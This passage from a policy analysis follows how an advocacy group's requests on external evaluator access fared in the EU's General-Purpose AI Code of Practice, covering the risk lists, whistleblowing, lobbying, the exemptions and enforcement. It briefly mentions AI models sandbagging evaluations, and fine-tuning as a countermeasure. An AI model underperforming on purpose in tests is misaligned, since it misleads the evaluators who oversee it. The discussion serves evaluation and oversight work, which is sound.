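| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | For "potential consideration" |
| Privacy | Optional | Signatories "commit to considering" it | For "potential consideration" |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Signatories "commit to considering" them | For "potential consideration" |

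Some participants had disliked the balance of risks from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the November list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face objected to the weight given to "remote and speculative risks". It thought this emphasis excluded smaller developers and was unlikely to prevent harm effectively.

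The March draft went further in the direction they opposed. The chairs said they had focused the list on risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with them better.

Pour Demain responded to this change by signing *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The other signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European office, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and The Future Society. They asked for fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to go on the compulsory list. They also warned that independent assessments would be worth less if they covered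 only the risks that providers chose.

The letter is the clearest evidence of a position Pour Demain itself took on the March draft. It shows that the organisation's public concerns extended beyond weapons, hacking and loss of control. It doesn't show how much priority Pour Demain gave the subject, since a joint letter reflects what its signatories could agree on. The letter describes all the signatories as arguing in detail across the Code, which suggests that Pour Demain was doing more than its public documents show.

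The signatories somewhat overstated the change. Only discrimination moved from the compulsory list to the optional one. Privacy and abusive images had never been compulsory, although the December draft would have required companies to consider them.

The legal question is more evenly balanced than the one about outside testing. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact because of the models' reach or their effects on, among other things, fundamental rights. The chairs stressed the first part of this definition. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) put more weight on Recital 110, which acknowledges international work that treats bias, discrimination and harms to privacy as risks. In March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act and representatives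 of the Spanish presidency of the Council wrote to Virkkunen to object that the change went against lawmakers' intent.

Harm to fundamental rights can be systemic, as the critics argue, because the definition mentions it explicitly. But the chairs are right that the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A fairly weak model can discriminate against job applicants, so it is doubtful that this risk always meets that condition. The letter's signatories replied that Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact, but that provision determines which models are in the systemic-risk class, not which risks their providers must assess. Keeping the December wording would have been a sensible compromise, since it at least obliged companies to consider these risks.

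### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger that a company hides from outside assessors, so whistleblowing rules can make up for some of the limits of testing. No public statement by Pour Demain on this provision has been found.

The November draft would have committed signatories to "appropriate whistleblowing protections" and to telling staff about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. In December, the chairs added detail from the EU's whistleblowing directive, which the AI Act already applies to reports of infringements. Companies with more than 50 employees would have to acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months and protect the person from "all forms of retaliation". Smaller companies were only encouraged to do the same.

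The March version was much shorter. Signatories would commit to "not retaliating against any worker providing information about systemic risks" to the AI Office or national authorities, and to reminding workers of the mailbox each year. The chairs had heard complaints that paraphrasing the directive could create legal confusion, so they moved the paraphrase to a possible recital.

The directive's own duties would still have applied, so this was less of a retreat than it looks. The new commitment also covered companies of every size and let workers report a systemic risk without having to show that anyone had broken the law. Its main gap was that it protected only reports to authorities, so an employee who warned an outside evaluator about a flawed test would have had no protection under it.

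### Lobbying before the final text

The signatories of the March letter feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. Part of this pressure came from the Code being voluntary, since companies unhappy with it could refuse to sign. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. Most of the companies with the most advanced models are American, so the dispute about testing had become part of a wider dispute between the US and the EU.

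Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that spring that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. The complaint has some basis. After the November draft, the chairs held dedicated workshops with providers, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and more followed in later rounds. The Commission said it would share minutes with everyone in the plenary, which made these meetings less secretive. For the last round, when the drafters had already written three versions, the Commission announced that the chairs also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

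On 25 June 2025, a coalition supporting stricter rules wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, calling for mandatory third-party testing and an AI Office safety unit of 100 people. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" when releasing models. If they were right, relying on companies' internal testing had become riskier while the drafters were still debating it. CAIDP's account of the letter does not mention Pour Demain.

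The Commission planned workshops for 2 and 3 July to present the final text and persuade companies to sign. CAIDP reported that major technology firms were still resisting.

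## The final Code compared with what Pour Demain asked for

The final Code kept outside evaluation as the default for the most capable models, despite the lobbying against it. It also partly met Pour Demain's main request by naming the parts of a model's internals that evaluators may need to examine. Both provisions are in the Safety and Security chapter, and most of the important details are in its appendices, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

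### Outside evaluators and their access

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. This is part of the full risk assessment a company carries out before placing a model on the market. For its most capable models, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update is based on a new round of assessment, although the company can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still valid.

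Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it. The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. That doesn't seem to rule out a fee, since an evaluator with many clients can take money from one without depending on it. The company chooses who tests its model and only has to explain the choice to the AI Office.

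External evaluators get access on the same terms as the company's own testing teams. Appendix 3.4 lists what this covers:

- **The model:** activations (the model's internal signals as it processes an input), gradients, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, all "as appropriate"
- **Information:** the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the test
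- **Time:** enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods
- **Resources:** adequate computing power, staff and engineering support

This is close to the combination in Pour Demain's brief, as OpenMined summarised it. Working with activations and gradients gives an evaluator much of what de facto white-box access offers, and seeing the training data and past results is a form of outside-the-box access.

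The main weakness is the phrase "as appropriate", which a reluctant company could treat as permission to offer very little. The glossary does define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that signatories should interpret every measure in light of that purpose. A company that withholds gradients should therefore be able to explain why the evaluators don't need them. But the company still makes the first judgement itself, and the text doesn't specify any risk for which evaluators always need to look inside the model.

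The access list omits fine-tuning, which is probably the most useful of the deeper methods. Appendix 3.2 does mention it as one way to bring out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk of sandbagging. External evaluators have to meet the same testing standard, so they have a good argument for getting fine-tuning access. The model version with the fewest safety measures also helps, because evaluators can measure its abilities without first undoing its refusals.

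A separate measure covers testing after release. Companies must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful, but the measure doesn't mention gradients or activations.

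### When a new model escapes outside evaluation

The final Code kept the March draft's two exemptions, one for models "similarly safe or safer" than an older model and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

Suppose a company put Model A on the market in June 2025. In late 2026, it wants to release a cheaper model, Lite, and a more powerful one, Model B. The company looks first at the risk of cyberattacks. The scores below are invented.

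| Model | General ability | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (June 2025) | 60 | 40 |
| Lite | 55 | 38 |
| Model B | 72 | 40 |

The company first has to show that Model A is a "safe reference model". Model A meets the condition on timing because it was on the market before the chapter came out. The company built Model A, so under the Code it counts as knowing the model well enough. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think Model A's risks are unacceptable. Model A might not meet this condition if, for example, criminals had already used it in a major attack.

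Both of Lite's scores are lower than Model A's, so it qualifies for the exemption if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The company repeats the comparison for every other systemic risk. If Lite passes each time, the company can release it without outside evaluation.

Model B is no better at hacking than Model A, but it fails the comparison because its general ability score is 72 and Model A's is 60. The general score counts in the comparison for every risk, so Model B needs external evaluators for all of them. Counting it for every risk is sensible, because a big improvement in general ability could make a model dangerous in ways that a narrow test misses.

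The harder cases lie between Lite and Model B. A company may disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and the text sets no number for "minor". If the company releases a model that scores 61 and completes the risk assessment for it, it can use that model as the reference for one that scores 62. The conditions don't limit how far a series of small steps can go. The AI Office could still object that the risk had materially increased, but it would have to notice the pattern.

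The reference model may also never have had an outside evaluation. Every model on the market before 10 July 2025 meets the timing condition without having gone through the Code's risk process. In their statement on the final text, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then available, so reference models could be fairly capable from the start. This will matter less as companies release models that clearly outperform those of 2025. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

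Model B could still avoid some outside testing if the company can't find qualified evaluators. The company has to start looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds evaluators for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, but nobody qualified to test for loss of control, it can rely on its own tests for that risk, with an allowance for the added uncertainty.

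Failed searches for evaluators should be rare if the Code covers few companies. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules on systemic risk, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't adjust the threshold or narrow the class of models in another way, companies could truthfully cite a shortage of evaluators.

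### Security of model weights and reports to the AI Office

The chapter responds to the objection that deeper access creates security risks mainly by requiring stronger protection. Companies must consider how giving evaluators access could endanger the model and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". This suggests that companies should usually respond to a security risk by running the test more safely rather than refusing access.

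Companies also have to protect their models against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Companies must consider "other expected threat actors" too, which could include governments, but the text gives no comparable description of them.

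Several required measures are also useful for secure outside testing. Companies must encrypt stored weights, limit who can access them and harden the interfaces people use to reach an unreleased model. They must also use, "as appropriate", hardware that protects weights while the model is running, the technology behind secure enclaves. Employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights must pass through background checks, and this requirement still applies under the appendix on external evaluators.

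Evaluators get less protection for their own secrets. The Code clearly forbids a company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of evaluators' tests without express permission, but it doesn't require technology that would stop the company from seeing the questions.

The AI Office can check much of this through the Model Report, which companies must provide by the time they release a model. It includes all the test results relevant to the risks, any available reports from external evaluators and a description of the access and resources the evaluators had. A company that used no external evaluator must justify this, and one that relied on a similar model must show how it meets the conditions. The AI Office could therefore see if a company had given evaluators only black-box access.

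This information may come late, though. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline. It first has to send an interim report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and whether external evaluators influenced the decision. The interim report doesn't have to include the justification for skipping external evaluation, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees that justification.

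The public gets much less. Companies publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The summaries must describe the risk assessment's results in general terms, but don't have to specify what access evaluators had.

### Each request against the final text

The table covers the requests in the brief, the March 2025 paper and the joint letter that Pour Demain signed that month. The paper is weaker evidence of Pour Demain's position than the brief or the letter.

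| Request | Where Pour Demain made it | Matching provision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine black-box testing with de facto white-box and outside-the-box access | Policy brief, 2024 | Appendix 3.4 lists gradients, activations and training data, but only "as appropriate" | Partly met |
| Let people outside the provider carry out deeper evaluations | Farrell's paper, March 2025 | Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators, with two exemptions, and gives them access on the same terms as internal teams | Met |
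| Protect the provider's model and data as well as the evaluators | Farrell's paper, and in part the brief | Appendix 4 protects the weights, and Appendix 3.5 restricts the use of evaluators' tests | Partly met |
| Create a transparent framework for external assessments that can expand | Farrell's paper, March 2025 | Appendix 3.5 sets qualifications, and Measure 7.4 requires reports to the AI Office | Partly met |
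| Add fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the compulsory risks | Joint letter, March 2025 | Appendix 1.1 requires companies to consider them, but Appendix 1.4 leaves them off the compulsory list | Not met |

The result for deeper external evaluations is the most debatable. Pour Demain wanted outsiders to be able to conduct them, and the Code goes further by making external evaluation the default. Evaluators with only black-box access will benefit little from this, but that is because of the access limits in the first row of the table.

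The Code provides only a limited framework for external assessments. It defines who counts as a qualified evaluator, and small companies can ask the AI Office for help. But it creates no register of approved evaluators and no common standard for their reports, so two companies could hire evaluators of very different quality and both plausibly claim to have met the requirement.

The final text gives more weight to the risks in the joint letter than the March draft did, even though the request failed. Companies must now draw on a list that includes discrimination, privacy and abusive images when they look for systemic risks. But if a company decides that one of these is not a systemic risk of its model, it doesn't need outside evaluators for it. The signatories' worry that companies would choose what outsiders examine is therefore still valid for all risks except the four compulsory ones.

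### What the final text left weak

Giulia Torchio and Samuel Goodger of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, published a critique of the Code, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, on 23 September 2025. Torchio and Goodger (2025) thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for "valuable contributions", but don't say what these were. The opinions are the authors' own, so the brief can't be taken as Pour Demain's verdict on the Code.

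Torchio and Goodger call the Code an acceptable compromise and welcome its provisions on external evaluation. They accept that the exemption for similar models may cause concern, but expect outside assessment to become the norm because companies want their new releases to stand out. This is plausible for flagship models like Model B, but less so for cheaper versions like Lite, which could still reach a very large number of users.

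They mainly object that regulators see the full report only when a company releases its model, when it may be too late to prevent harm. They want companies to share interim reports before deployment. This is a good criticism. The AI Office should receive a company's general safety framework about a week before release, but the framework doesn't contain the new model's test results. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months before it has to bring in outside evaluators for a release.

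However, the final text still includes safeguards during development, contrary to what they suggest. Companies must run lighter tests throughout a model's life and may continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. The text lacks an outside check on those judgements.

Torchio and Goodger also criticise the removal of the commitment to protect whistleblowers. Not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities is now just an example, one of seven possible signs of a "healthy risk culture". The EU's whistleblowing directive still applies, but the chairs acknowledged the limits of current legal protection and recommended a dedicated AI Office channel that accepts anonymous reports.

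The brief gives the final Code too much credit for its list of risks. It welcomes the final version for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks, but Appendix 1.4 still singles out four that every signatory must assess. The brief's recommendation to add discrimination in a later revision would matter most if discrimination became one of those four.

### Pour Demain since July 2025

There is no known public assessment of the final Code by Pour Demain. Its experts stayed involved in the debate after the Code was published, helping with the European Policy Centre's brief, but this does not show whether they considered the Code a success.

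Pour Demain's most relevant later work is the January 2026 paper on evaluators' access that Tlaie co-wrote after joining the organisation. The paper points out that the Code doesn't explain what appropriate access means in practice, and proposes a preliminary set of access levels. This suggests that at least one person at Pour Demain considered the wording on access unfinished. The paper also shifts the question from whether outsiders should have deeper access to how much they need for a particular test, which is more useful for a company trying to follow the Code.

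The OECD also lists Farrell as a member of its Expert Group on AI Incidents, though the undated profile doesn't show when this work began. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the information that the Code requires. Nothing connects Pour Demain to the template, but it has the kind of practical detail that the provisions on evaluators' access still lack.

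### Signatories and enforcement up to December 2026

The number of signatories has fallen, but the companies that matter most for outside evaluation, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have stayed. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 companies, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter alone. A later version has 21, again plus xAI. Eight companies are no longer listed, among them Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes.

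Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are on neither list, so they haven't promised to use external evaluators. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a natural place to agree on what counts as adequate access.

Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A new model could therefore face enforcement a year before the older model its provider uses as a safe reference.

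The Commission's power to demand access to models matters for Pour Demain's case because it applies whether or not a company signed the Code. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This could allow deeper testing if a company gives its chosen evaluators too little access. However, the Commission can use this power only to check compliance when it has too little information, or to investigate systemic risks, so it can't replace routine testing before release.

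The Code is due for review by 2027 at the latest, according to Torchio and Goodger. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. They also backed the call for an AI Office safety unit of 100 people. Without enough technical staff, the AI Office would struggle to judge whether a company had good reasons to withhold access or to call a model similarly safe.

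The evidence on how companies use outside evaluators is limited and mostly predates enforcement. By November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) was using the Code's appendices as a benchmark for eight AI developers, including some that hadn't signed the Code. It describes the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe", but the company makes that comparison itself, so the exemption is less strict than this wording suggests.

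The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released after the Act's rules took effect, had less than a week to test it. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. The shorter period doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and the AI Office had promised signatories a year of leniency. But it shows that a signatory can involve respected outsiders and still give them much less time than the Code suggests.

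According to the Future of Life Institute, access to models' internals was also still rare in April 2026. However, the institute relied partly on recent academic work and may not have done a new survey of companies.
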